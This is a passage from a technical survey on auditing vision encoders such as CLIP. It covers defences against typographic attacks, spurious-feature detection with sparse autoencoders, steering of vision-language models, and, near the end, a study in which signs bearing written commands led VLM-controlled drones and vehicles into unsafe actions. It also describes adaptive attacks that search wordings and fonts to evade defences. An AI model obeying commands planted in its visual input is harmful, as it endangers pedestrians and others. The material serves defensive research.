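The second score, the normalised text attribution score (nTAS), measures how much a feature depends on the text patches. If a(j) is the head's attention on patch j and g(j) is how strongly that patch's contribution matches the feature, the feature's total input is Σ a(k) g(k). The effect of slightly raising the pre-softmax attention score for patch j is

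attribution(j) = a(j) × (g(j) − Σ a(k) g(k))

The attribution is positive only if patch j supports the feature more than the average patch does, weighted by attention. To get nTAS, the method sets negative attributions to zero and averages them separately over text patches and other patches:

nTAS = text average / (text average + other average)

Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on a text patch, 0.3 on a dog and 0.2 on grass. For one feature, the values of g are 2, 2 and 0, so their attention-weighted sum is 1.6. Subtracting this sum from each g and multiplying by the patch's attention gives attributions of 0.2 for the text, 0.12 for the dog and −0.32 for the grass. With negative attributions set to zero, the average is 0.2 for text patches and 0.06 for the others, which gives an nTAS of 0.77. For another feature of the same head, g is 0, 4 and 0. The text patch now has a negative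 attribution and the nTAS is 0, even though half of the head's attention is on the text. Dyslexify's attention score is the same for both features.

Liu and colleagues set α to 1 for the heads they identified. The table gives averages over the five models, in per cent. The last column covers ImageNet photographs to which an image generator added neon signs, billboards and other realistic text.

| Method | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Inserted text |
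|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Heads chosen by Clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by nTAS | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling with heads chosen by Clarity. The Dyslexify row comes from a rerun on less data. Hufe and colleagues' own figures average 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three real sets, which narrows the gap and puts Dyslexify slightly ahead on PAINT. The average loss on ordinary images was at most one point, but the loss was 3.3 points for the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, with heads chosen by Clarity.

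### Acting only when a head fires strongly

Permanent suppression affects every image, including those without any text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate. For each chosen head, they measure the length φ of the vector that it adds to the CLS token, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ on images without text. In use, the gate suppresses the head only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

With μ = 2.0, σ = 0.5 and θ = 1, an image with φ = 3.1 triggers suppression of the head, but one with φ = 2.3 does not. The check adds little computation because the network already calculates almost everything needed for φ.

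The gate cut the loss on ViT-bigG/14 from 3.3 points to 0.4, but it also weakened the protection. With heads chosen by Clarity, average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.8% on Disentangling and from 69.9% to 67.7% on RTA-100. The method is only partly label-free when the gate is used, because the team chose θ for each model by maximising accuracy on attacked images with known classes. They also tuned the nTAS cut-off on artificial attacks. The method needs no such images only when it permanently suppresses heads chosen by Clarity.

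### Is the dictionary necessary?

Switching off arbitrary heads can also reduce typographic errors, so Liu and colleagues tested 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each the same size as the set chosen by Clarity. On average, these random sets changed accuracy on the inserted-text images by between −5 and +8 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 12 points. The chosen heads did better than the best random set in every model, though the margin in ViT-bigG/14 was only 0.2 points. The choice of heads therefore matters, especially for preserving accuracy on ordinary images.

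The case for a separate dictionary per head is weaker. A single dictionary for the whole attention block reconstructed the block's output better, and selecting heads by the nTAS computed from it gave slightly larger gains. A simple gradient measure that uses no dictionary ranked the heads better than nTAS on both models tested. The separate dictionaries clearly helped only with Clarity. On ViT-B/16, Clarity's correlation with the measured benefit fell from 0.71 to 0.49 when it was computed from the shared dictionary.

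*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, scores heads without training anything. It draws random directions in each head's output space, 16 for every dimension, and averages nTAS over them. Any one random direction means little, but the average shows how much the head's output depends on the text patches. The procedure uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute on one graphics card. Accuracy reached 71.7% on RTA-100 and 77.0% on the inserted-text images, slightly above the trained dictionaries' 70.8% and 76.7%, from the same starting accuracy. An auditor who only needs a defence can probably skip the dictionary, though it is still useful for examining what a suspicious head responds to.

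The term "text-reading head" may be too strong. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, nTAS ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 almost exactly as before, with a correlation of 0.98. The score evidently responds to the look of writing, whether or not it is legible. On this model, even a blank border around the picture gave a fairly good ranking, so some of the chosen heads may respond to borders in general.

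Clarity is less reliable when the images used for scoring repeat the same few words, because CLIP's embeddings of those images become more alike and text features start to look coherent. With only five different words, clarity's correlation with measured benefit dropped from 0.61 to 0.17 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero on ViT-H/14. Comparing the same images in DINOv2's embedding space avoided the problem, presumably because DINOv2 was not trained to match images with text.

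Head rankings seem more repeatable than individual SAE features. On ViT-B/16, the Clarity rankings of heads from three dictionaries with different random seeds had correlations of at least 0.989.

### Data, cost and a simpler fix

The defences differ a good deal in what an auditor has to supply:

| Defence | Data | Preparation | Cost per image in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | labelled images, with and without added words | 4 to 11 hours | almost none |
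| SAE suppression | images to train the SAE, then labelled images with and without words | training one SAE | one pass through the SAE |
| Dyslexify | labelled images, with and without added words | 1 to 7 hours | none |
| Per-head transcoders | unlabelled images; labelled attacks to tune the gate | training on the last fifth of the layers | none, or a small calculation per head |
| Random directions | 1,280 unlabelled images with added words | under a minute | almost none |
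| Text detector and blur | none | none | one pass through the detector |

Hufe and colleagues measured the hours for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on the three smaller models, using one high-end graphics card and all of ImageNet-100's training images. They report that Dyslexify finds nearly the same heads with far fewer images, but that may not always hold. When Liu and colleagues reran Dyslexify with about 1,280 images to compare it with their random directions, ViT-H/14 scored 53.9% on Disentangling, compared with 72.2% in the original work.

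The last row of the table is awkward for the whole approach. At a reviewer's request, Hufe and colleagues ran an ordinary text detector on each image and blurred any text it found before passing the image to CLIP. On ImageNet-100 with printed words, this beat Dyslexify for all five models, by 2 to 11 points, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 0.3 points. They point out that the detector has to run on every image and doesn't help explain the encoder. Both points are true, but a company that wants a safer product may care more about the higher accuracy.

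The blurring test used clean, printed fonts, which are easy to detect. The detector might miss a faint or handwritten note, which could still influence CLIP. Combining blurring with head suppression was mostly no better than blurring alone in this test. An auditor should run the blurring baseline on the product's own images before recommending any change to the encoder's internals.

### When the system needs to read

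Suppressing these heads impairs useful reading as well as harmful reading. Hufe and colleagues measured the loss on IIIT5K, a set of cropped photographs of words, by having CLIP pick the right word from a short list. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% in the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% in the largest. The researchers recommend the altered models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. A skin-lesion classifier probably meets that condition, but a hospital robot that has to obey a "Do not enter" sign doesn't, unless a separate component reads signs for it.

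The gate leaves images without text unaffected, but it doesn't solve this problem because a useful sign is likely to trigger it just as a malicious note does. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their method reduces the model's ability to read text.

Another option is to let the user decide what the encoder should attend to. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction, such as to ignore any text, along with the image. Ordinary models had 48.3% accuracy on ImageNet pictures with a misleading text sticker in the middle, and this encoder did better when instructed to ignore text. The method requires a new encoder, so developers can't use it to repair a product already in use.

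### Patch tokens and attackers who adapt

Dyslexify protects only the CLS token, so text in an image still reaches vision-language models that use patch tokens. To cover this case, Liu and colleagues zeroed the chosen heads' entire output for every token in the encoders of three vision-language models. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text.

The effect was small. On the easiest questions, Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 74.2% to 76.3% and Gemma 3 12B from 50.7% to 51.7%, while InternVL3.5 8B didn't change. Gemma still gave the answer written in the image to 47% of these questions. In a single comparison on Gemma, suppressing an equally large random set of heads from the same layers worked as well on the easy and medium questions. The large zero-shot gains on CLIP did not carry over to these models, perhaps because the patch tokens keep enough of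 the letters' shapes for the language model to read them itself.

All these results also come from attacks designed without the defence in mind. Hufe and colleagues consider a test with adaptive attacks infeasible because placing words in an image isn't differentiable, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. But an attacker could instead try several hundred combinations of wording, font, size and position and keep whatever works. Liu and colleagues list plausible ways round their method: strongly warped letters, handwriting, very low contrast, and text that acts through heads the method didn't select. An attacker could also try to get past the gate with writing just weak enough to stay below θ.

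An auditor can run this kind of search against the defended encoder with a script that renders text onto the product's images. The search should score the output that the product uses. The auditor should then print the most successful labels and photograph them in the real setting, since a camera may blur or crop labels that worked on screen.

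## Finding and removing spurious features

Written words are one kind of spurious feature, a cue that correlated with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Others include the lake behind a duck and the scrubs on a nurse. An encoder that relies on the lake may fail to recognise a duck on grass. Researchers often call reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was following the questioner's facial expressions. Hans couldn't answer without seeing the questioner's face.

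An auditor who already suspects a spurious cue starts by splitting the images according to whether they contain it. Otherwise, the auditor has to search for features that affect the output more than they should.

### Testing a suspected cue

The usual test bed is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each kind of bird appears on each background, which makes four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Another standard test uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The model classifies each face as male or female, and blond hair is the misleading cue.

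Joseph and colleagues used SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32 for both tests:

1. Split the training images into those with the cue and those without.

2. In one layer, select every feature j whose average strength is higher with the cue by more than a threshold τ:

   average h(j) with the cue > average h(j) without the cue + τ

3. Set the selected features to zero and measure each group's accuracy on validation images. Repeat for values of τ from 0.000001 to 1.

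4. Choose τ from these results, then measure accuracy on separate test images.

They chose τ in two ways. The strict rule looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed rule favoured the worst group and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. This table gives worst-group accuracy at the best layer:

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 77.8% | 22.4% |
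| Selected SAE features, strict rule | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Selected SAE features, relaxed rule | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| CLIP's own neurons, relaxed rule | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Random SAE features, relaxed rule | 78.9% | 22.6% |

The selected features clearly did better than random ones, so the procedure finds something relevant to the cue. But each figure is the best result across 12 layers and, for SAE features, several dictionaries, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new data.

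The best layers were 2 and 5 for Waterbirds and 7 to 9 for CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue, such as a background, is easiest to isolate in early layers, before it mixes with other information, while a local cue, such as hair colour, is easiest to isolate in later layers. Two cues are too few to establish this, so an auditor should try every layer.

Before removing a cue, the auditor should also check that the model uses it. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tried a Waterbirds test on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, then dropped it because none of them seemed to have learned the correlation between bird and background. If accuracy is about the same with and without the misleading cue, there is no dependence on the cue for an ablation to remove.

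### How far ablation is from a repair

The gains under the strict rule are tiny. CelebA's worst-group scores move in steps of 0.56 points, which implies a group of about 180 photographs, so the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% amounts to six more photographs classified correctly. Even under the relaxed rule, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after the repair is 36.6%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

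There are several possible reasons. The SAE's reconstruction error may still contain information about the background, or that information may be spread across many weak features below the threshold. The class names may also contribute. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", so CLIP's text encoder may give it an embedding close to those of lake pictures, regardless of changes to the image encoder.

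Two simpler repairs change only the classifier, not the encoder. Last-layer retraining fits a new linear classifier to the frozen vectors, using equal numbers of images from each group. Reweighting keeps all the images but gives the rare ones more weight. With 950 waterbirds on water and 50 on land, each land photograph would get 19 times the weight, so relying on the background would harm weighted accuracy on the land group as much as it helped on the water group.

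Joseph and colleagues don't compare ablation with either repair, so their results give no reason to prefer it. Ablation also doesn't save any labelling, because it needs cue labels to select features and group labels to choose τ. An auditor should run both simpler repairs first. Ablation is more useful when there is no classifier to retrain, such as when a language model receives the vectors, or for testing whether a feature matters.

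Retraining on SAE features instead of the original vectors doesn't guarantee robustness either. When Olson and colleagues did this with CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.7% to 81.9%, but accuracy on difficult natural photographs fell from 42.1% to 39.6%.

### Attributing a match to features

When nobody suspects a particular cue, the auditor needs to know which features produced a given output. A feature's strength is a poor guide to this, because, as *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out, the features most important for reconstructing an activation need not be the ones that help with the task. On one set of small photographs, amplifying all of an image's active features raised CLIP's accuracy by 4.1 points. Using similar images and their true labels to choose which features to amplify raised it by 21.4 points. The labels explain most of that difference,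 since using them without an SAE raised accuracy by 20.2 points.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, measure each feature's contribution directly. Let y be the cosine similarity between an image and a text such as "person". The attribution of feature j is its activation times the gradient:

R(j) = h(j) × ∂y/∂h(j)

The gradient is the rate at which y changes as the feature gets stronger. Multiplying it by the feature's strength estimates how much y would fall if the feature were turned off. One backward pass gives this estimate for every feature, whereas real ablations would need a separate run for each.

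A cheaper method, a form of the logit lens, reads off the feature's direction and compares it with the text. Call that cosine L(j). It is the same for every image and ignores how strongly the feature fires. For features in CLIP's last layer, Dreyer and colleagues show that the attribution is approximately

R(j) ≈ h(j) × scale × (L(j) − y × cos(d(j), x))

where x is the image embedding, d(j) is the feature's direction after projection into the same space, and the scale is a positive number that depends on the lengths of the vectors. The subtracted term is there because cosine similarity ignores length. A feature that points almost the same way as the whole embedding mostly makes it longer, which hardly changes the match.

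Suppose an image matches "person" with y = 0.30. A "corridor" feature has L = 0.25 and a cosine of 0.9 with the embedding, so the bracket is 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.9 = −0.02. A "hand" feature has L = 0.20 and a cosine of 0.1, so its bracket is 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.17. Ranking features by direction alone would put "corridor" first, but the attribution shows that "hand" supports the match and that removing "corridor" would slightly improve it.

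To test the scores, Dreyer and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet photographs and switched off the ten highest-scoring features one at a time. Choosing features by activation times gradient lowered the match with the correct class name the most. It also restored the match fastest when they started with every feature off and switched the highest-scoring ones back on. Choosing them by activation times L(j) came close in the first test but often did worse in the second.

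Averaging attributions over many images requires more care. When the team averaged over random photographs instead of photographs of the relevant class, reading off directions worked better than the attributions. An auditor who wants to know what drives "person" should therefore average over images of people.

### Two flags for unexpected reliance

Attribution ranks the features, but most of those at the top will be legitimate. Dreyer and colleagues use two flags to pick out the suspicious ones.

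The mismatch flag marks a feature that has high relevance but doesn't fit the expected words. To measure the fit, they average the embeddings of the feature's top images in a separate CLIP model and compare the average with the text:

match = cos(average image, "person") − cos(average image, empty text)

The outlier flag marks a feature that matters far more than usual. It needs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the feature's relevance on reference images of the class:

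z = (R(j) − μ) / σ, flagged if z > 3

Suppose a hospital robot's encoder finds a strong match with "person" in a photograph of a training mannequin dressed in scrubs. The auditor has set the mismatch flag to mark features with a relevance of at least 0.020 and a match of at most 0.05:

| Feature | Relevance here | Match with "person" | Usual relevance (μ ± σ) | z | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
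| Face | 0.030 | 0.12 | 0.028 ± 0.006 | 0.3 | none |
| Hospital scrubs | 0.030 | −0.02 | 0.026 ± 0.005 | 0.8 | mismatch |
| Mannequin | 0.030 | 0.08 | 0.006 ± 0.004 | 6.0 | outlier |

The outlier flag misses the scrubs because nearly everyone in the reference images wore them, so heavy reliance on scrubs looks normal. It will always miss a shortcut that appears throughout the reference set. The mismatch flag misses the mannequin, which looks enough like a person to fit the word. An auditor needs both flags, and the reference images should come from more varied places than the training data.

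The cut-off of 3 is a rule of thumb. It assumes that relevance scores roughly follow a bell curve, but these SAEs allow only 64 active features per image, so most features score zero on most images.

### What the search found in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the last layer of several CLIP models. They looked for strong features that didn't fit any of ImageNet's larger set of class names, using a feature's strength as a stand-in for its relevance. They found features for "clipart", "game rendering", watermarks and car logos.

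For the outlier flag, they worked with CLIP ViT-B/16. They measured each feature's usual relevance on about 200 images per class, then looked at images from other classes that matched the class name nearly as well. After checking the flagged features by hand, they had four kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with better prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
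| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cue | 57 | −0.005 |

AUC is the probability that a random image of the class scores higher than a random misleading one. The better prompts, which used fuller class descriptions and several templates, helped with ambiguous words and with writing but made no difference to spurious cues. Two thirds of the failures came from the wording of the class name, so an auditor of a zero-shot classifier should try clearer names before looking for a fault in the encoder.

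Larger CLIP models did better on all of this, though even the largest, ViT-H/14, still had problems. Some of the improvement may come from how the team chose the cases. They collected failures of ViT-B/16 and then tested other models on them, so ViT-B/16 was bound to do badly, and failures specific to the larger models wouldn't appear.

Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings. These were more reliable than text prompts when names were ambiguous or images contained writing, but less reliable when images contained spurious cues. This is probably because a classifier can learn spurious correlations from its training data, whereas a text prompt isn't fitted to that data.

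### A skin-lesion classifier

The same team looked for this problem in WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings of 3,629 images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and 4,000 images of other lesions to tell the two apart. Two of the features with the highest relevance for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background and contributed, on average, 4.9% and 2.8% of the total relevance.

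To test whether the tint affected the diagnosis, the researchers doubled the red channel of the test images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The redder image made the classifier more likely to call any lesion harmless. Doubling the red channel is a severe change, so ordinary differences in lighting would probably have a smaller effect.

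For the repair, they took non-melanoma images and subtracted the average embedding of those where one of the tint features was weak from the average of those where it was strong. This gave a "red" direction u. They then retrained the classifier on altered embeddings:

x′ = x + 0.5 × (p − 0.5) × u

with p drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each image. Any weight the classifier places on u now adds noise to its score, so training shrinks that weight. With the new classifier, the same red tint lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

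This is a form of last-layer retraining and a far more substantial repair than the ablations on Waterbirds. The SAE helped find the cue without anyone having to name it in advance, but the repair itself needed only a direction and a new linear classifier.

The retraining also made the strongest tint feature count towards melanoma instead of against it. Dreyer and colleagues say this is valid if the feature now reflects redness in the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red. If it still responds to the background, the classifier still relies on a spurious feature, now as evidence for melanoma.

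### Faults that every later system inherits

This repair didn't change WhyLesion-CLIP itself, so another clinic that trains its own classifier on the encoder could end up with the same fault. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied this kind of inherited fault in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). They use "unsupervised" for any encoder trained without labels for the final task, which includes CLIP. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of them work, warns that such a fault can spread to every specialised model built on the encoder.

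The BiLRP method needs neither a classifier nor labels. It takes two images that an encoder represents as similar and divides the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each image. Applied to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, it showed that two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients were represented as similar largely because both carried text annotations. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. But on the more varied of its two data sources, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the test X-rays from people who didn't have it, which is about ten of only 25 images.

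They also trained classifiers on ordinary encoders to distinguish kinds of truck and kinds of fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are self-supervised encoders that, like DINOv2, learn by matching altered views of the same image.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with a logo added | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
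| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The self-supervised encoders ignored the logo, but BiLRP showed that they responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method, which rewards an encoder for matching two crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle of the photograph appears in most crops. If the encoder barely represents the fish, a classifier trained on top has little to use except the person.

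An auditor therefore can't assume that training without text removes shortcuts. The evidence doesn't cover DINOv2, and all the encoders the researchers tested used an older architecture, ResNet-50. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the channels that responded most to text, which raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without reducing accuracy on the original images. Unlike replacing a single system's classifier, repairing the encoder can help every system built on it.

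### Cues that people cannot see

An auditor can recognise a logo or a person in a feature's top images, but some cues leave almost no visible trace. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) studied cues of this kind, such as JPEG compression strength or camera model, and found that simple classifiers could recover them from the vectors of many encoders. The top images for a feature that responds to such a cue could have nothing visible in common, so an auditor might dismiss the feature as meaningless.

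To measure the harm, the researchers classified each image by its nearest neighbours among the encoder's vectors. In one run, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In another run, they swapped the two. The sensitivity is the difference in accuracy:

sensitivity = |accuracy when the right class shares the compression − accuracy when the wrong classes share it|

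An encoder that ignores compression would score zero.

Stojnić and colleagues trace the problem to accidental patterns in the training data. In a large set of web images, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this explanation, they made several versions of ImageNet, recompressed so that each class tended to have its own compression setting, and trained a network on each version. The stronger the link between class and compression, the more the network's answers depended on compression. Networks trained with a stronger link were also better at identifying cameras, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

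Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. The two explanations are compatible, because the training method can determine whether the encoder uses a cue in the data. DINOv2 is among the least sensitive encoders, and its training randomly blurs images, changes their colours and turns some grey. When Stojnić and colleagues added the same changes to the training of an ordinary classifier, its sensitivity fell sharply.

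One fix for an encoder already in use is to train a linear layer whose output stays close to the original vectors but makes the compression setting hard to predict. This made CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, among others, less sensitive to compression. For the hospital robot, a simpler precaution is to repeat the image tests with every camera and compression setting it may use.

### Following shortcuts through the layers

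Dreyer and colleagues examined only CLIP's last layer, where a shortcut may already have mixed with other information. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search all the layers at once with a cross-layer transcoder. This dictionary reads the input of each MLP block and uses the resulting features to predict the outputs of that block and later ones. The link from feature s to a later feature t is

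link(s, t) = share of cases where both fire × (what s writes · what t reads)

The inner product of two features comes from the dictionary's weights, so it is the same for every image. Multiplying it by how often the two features fire together removes links between features that rarely do. The method looks for shortcuts by comparing link strength with joint firing, without labelled cues.

For 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly linked earlier features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features didn't lower it. DINO's accuracy fell less, from 76% to 62%. They also report that intervening on the features behind individual predictions gave an 11.0% improvement over comparable methods on Waterbirds.

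The links leave out attention, the only way a background patch can affect the CLS token, so the map may miss part of a shortcut's route. A strong link also doesn't show that a cue is spurious. "Wheel" and "road" could both have strong links to "bus", and someone still has to decide which of them the system should use.

### When a background is proper evidence

That decision depends on the task and the place. Suppose a blurred photograph leaves a classifier equally unsure whether a bird is a duck or a pheasant. If 90% of duck photographs and 10% of pheasant photographs show water, the evidence from a lake in the background is

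P(water | duck) / P(water | pheasant) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

This makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of a duck, so it is reasonable to use the lake as a cue. On a farm where both birds live beside a pond, the ratio is 1 and the cue provides no evidence. The encoder is the same in both places, so looking inside it can't show whether the cue is spurious.

A cue can also be relevant but insufficient. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies vision-language models that judge whether a construction worker is in danger of being struck by a machine. The models raise false alarms because workers and machines often appear together, even when their positions show no danger. An excavator is real evidence of a hazard, so removing the "excavator" feature would be a mistake. The model should instead give more weight to the distance between worker and machine.

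For each cue, an auditor can ask whether the right action would change if only that cue changed. Replacing a visitor's dark coat with scrubs shouldn't affect whether a hospital robot stops, so relying on scrubs for that decision is a fault. But if the robot also has to find a nurse to receive a delivery, scrubs are useful evidence. The auditor should then correct the part of the system that decides when to stop and leave scrubs in the shared encoder. The location where a feature fires doesn't show whether the feature is spurious, since DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features fire on the background but depend on the object. Some cues are positions rather than visible things, as when a robot reaches for the place where an object stood during training.

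*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2026) uses a large vision-language model to classify whether a group of image regions shows a spurious cue. One of its measures is the share of spurious groups that the model classifies as spurious. A model that classified every group as spurious would get a perfect score on this measure, so an auditor who uses such a model should also count how often it classifies valid cues as spurious.

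## Tracing visual features into language models and agents

A feature that changes CLIP's own classifications may make no difference to a chatbot or robot built on CLIP. The language model receives hundreds of patch vectors along with the user's question, and the rest of this input may outweigh the feature. To find out whether a feature matters, an auditor changes it inside the encoder, keeps the language model unchanged, and compares the answers with and without the change.

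### Steering LLaVA from inside its encoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM. In LLaVA, an adapter passes patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of a large CLIP model to the language model Vicuna. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on that CLIP layer, with 64 times as many features as the vectors have coordinates, and inserted it just before the adapter. They then set one feature to a chosen strength on every patch, left the others unchanged, and rebuilt the patch vectors from the result.

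In one demonstration, the researchers gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the strength of a "pencil" feature, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They also used negative strengths to suppress concepts. LLaVA normally described one photograph as strawberries and knives on a cutting board. As they lowered the strength of a "knife" feature, the knives in the description first became wooden utensils and then disappeared, while the board and strawberries remained. Someone who read only that description would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

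To measure the effect of steering, the researchers set a single feature to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what the image showed in one word. They then took the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that activate the feature most. On a white image, steering 1,000 features one at a time raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, steering ten features raised it from 0.211 to 0.263. For comparison, photographs scored 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. Steering therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the unsteered score and the score for a correct name. The paper reports the rise on the white image as an improvement of about 22% over the unsteered score.

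These results show that changing a single direction in the encoder can change the language model's answer. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because no real photograph shows a pencil on every patch. The SAE also never produces negative strengths, so the knife experiment goes further than switching a feature off. Inserting the SAE may change some answers by itself, because the rebuilt vectors leave out its reconstruction error. An auditor can measure this effect by running the model with the SAE in place and no feature changed. The more relevant safety test is then to set the feature to zero on images where it activates naturally.

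### Steering with Sparse CLIP

Sparse CLIP doesn't need an inserted SAE because its own embedding is sparse. Qin and colleagues connected the sparser of their two models to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B through a two-layer adapter. They trained the adapter first, then the adapter and language model together on 2.5 million questions about images. The resulting VLM did about as well as one built on ordinary CLIP. It scored 70.6 against ordinary CLIP's 67.2 on questions about diagrams, 48.5 against 48.9 on questions about text in images, and 80.7 against 80.8 on a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image.

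Researchers steered the VLM by typing a word, finding the features that the word activated most in the text encoder, and changing those features in the image's representation. This could make the VLM describe a dog as a cat, or keep the word "password" out of its description.

They then tested steering on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they set the top features of the correct label to zero and raised those of another label chosen at random. The answers shifted from the correct label towards the new one. But with high strengths and many altered features, the model increasingly produced abnormally long, corrupted answers. A strength of 2.0 on one or two features worked without much corruption.

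Qin and colleagues conclude that suppression effectively removes a concept from the output. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because every trial also boosted a competing concept. The answers moved further from the correct label as the boost got stronger, so the boost probably caused part of the effect. An auditor who wants to know whether a model needs a cue should suppress that cue without boosting another concept.

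### Dictionaries inside the multimodal model

If an encoder feature has no effect on the answer, the next step is to find where its influence stops, which requires features inside the language model as well. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the hidden states of the multimodal models LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has a CLIP encoder, and Chameleon-7B, which converts images into tokens from a fixed list and processes them together with text tokens. The dictionaries' training data came from web documents that mix pictures and text.

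They also trained ordinary SAEs on text alone and applied them to the same models. On Chameleon, the text-only SAE activated an average of 24,758 features per token, compared with 50 for the multimodal one, and reconstructed the hidden states worse than replacing them with zeros. So an auditor can't simply use a text-only SAE to inspect how a model handles images. Transfer worked better in the other direction, as an SAE trained on LLaVA-NeXT with images and text also reconstructed the activations of Mistral-7B, the language model on which LLaVA-NeXT is based.

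To test whether the features followed image content, Lou and colleagues ranked the patches of ImageNet photographs by how many features each activated and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. In a photograph of a dog, little but the dog remained. Accuracy was close to the full-image level when half of the patches were kept and near 70% when a quarter were kept, well above the result for randomly chosen patches.

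They also gave each feature a cross-modal weight. For feature j, take the K text tokens and the K image tokens that activate it most, and average the cosine similarities of their hidden states:

weight(j) = (1/K) Σ cos(text token n, image token n)

A training example's score is the sum of the weights of its active features. Lou and colleagues used such scores to choose data for preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers. For LLaVA-NeXT, training on the highest-scoring 20% of examples gave 108% of the full set's benchmark score. Selecting half of the data with a simpler count of features active on both text and image tokens gave 115%. These gains suggest that the features are relevant to the model's performance. However, because the score is a sum, it may also favour long or crowded examples that activate many features.

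An auditor can use the two kinds of dictionary together for tracing. Suppose the auditor suppresses a "person" feature in a hospital robot's encoder. If a "person" feature in the language model weakens and the robot still stops, the controller has other evidence. If the language model's feature doesn't change, the information either reaches it by another route or never depended on the suppressed feature. Lou and colleagues list embodied systems, such as robots, among the uses they haven't tested.

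### Commands written in the scene

An outsider can use written text to influence an agent without touching its software. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with short written commands on VLM-controlled drones and vehicles. An attack counted as a success when the VLM gave the answer the attacker wanted: to land on a crowded roof, to drive or turn while pedestrians crossed, or to identify a civilian car as the police car that a drone was looking for. On the real vehicle, a small robot car, an attack succeeded when the VLM ordered the car to keep driving towards an obstacle.

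| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
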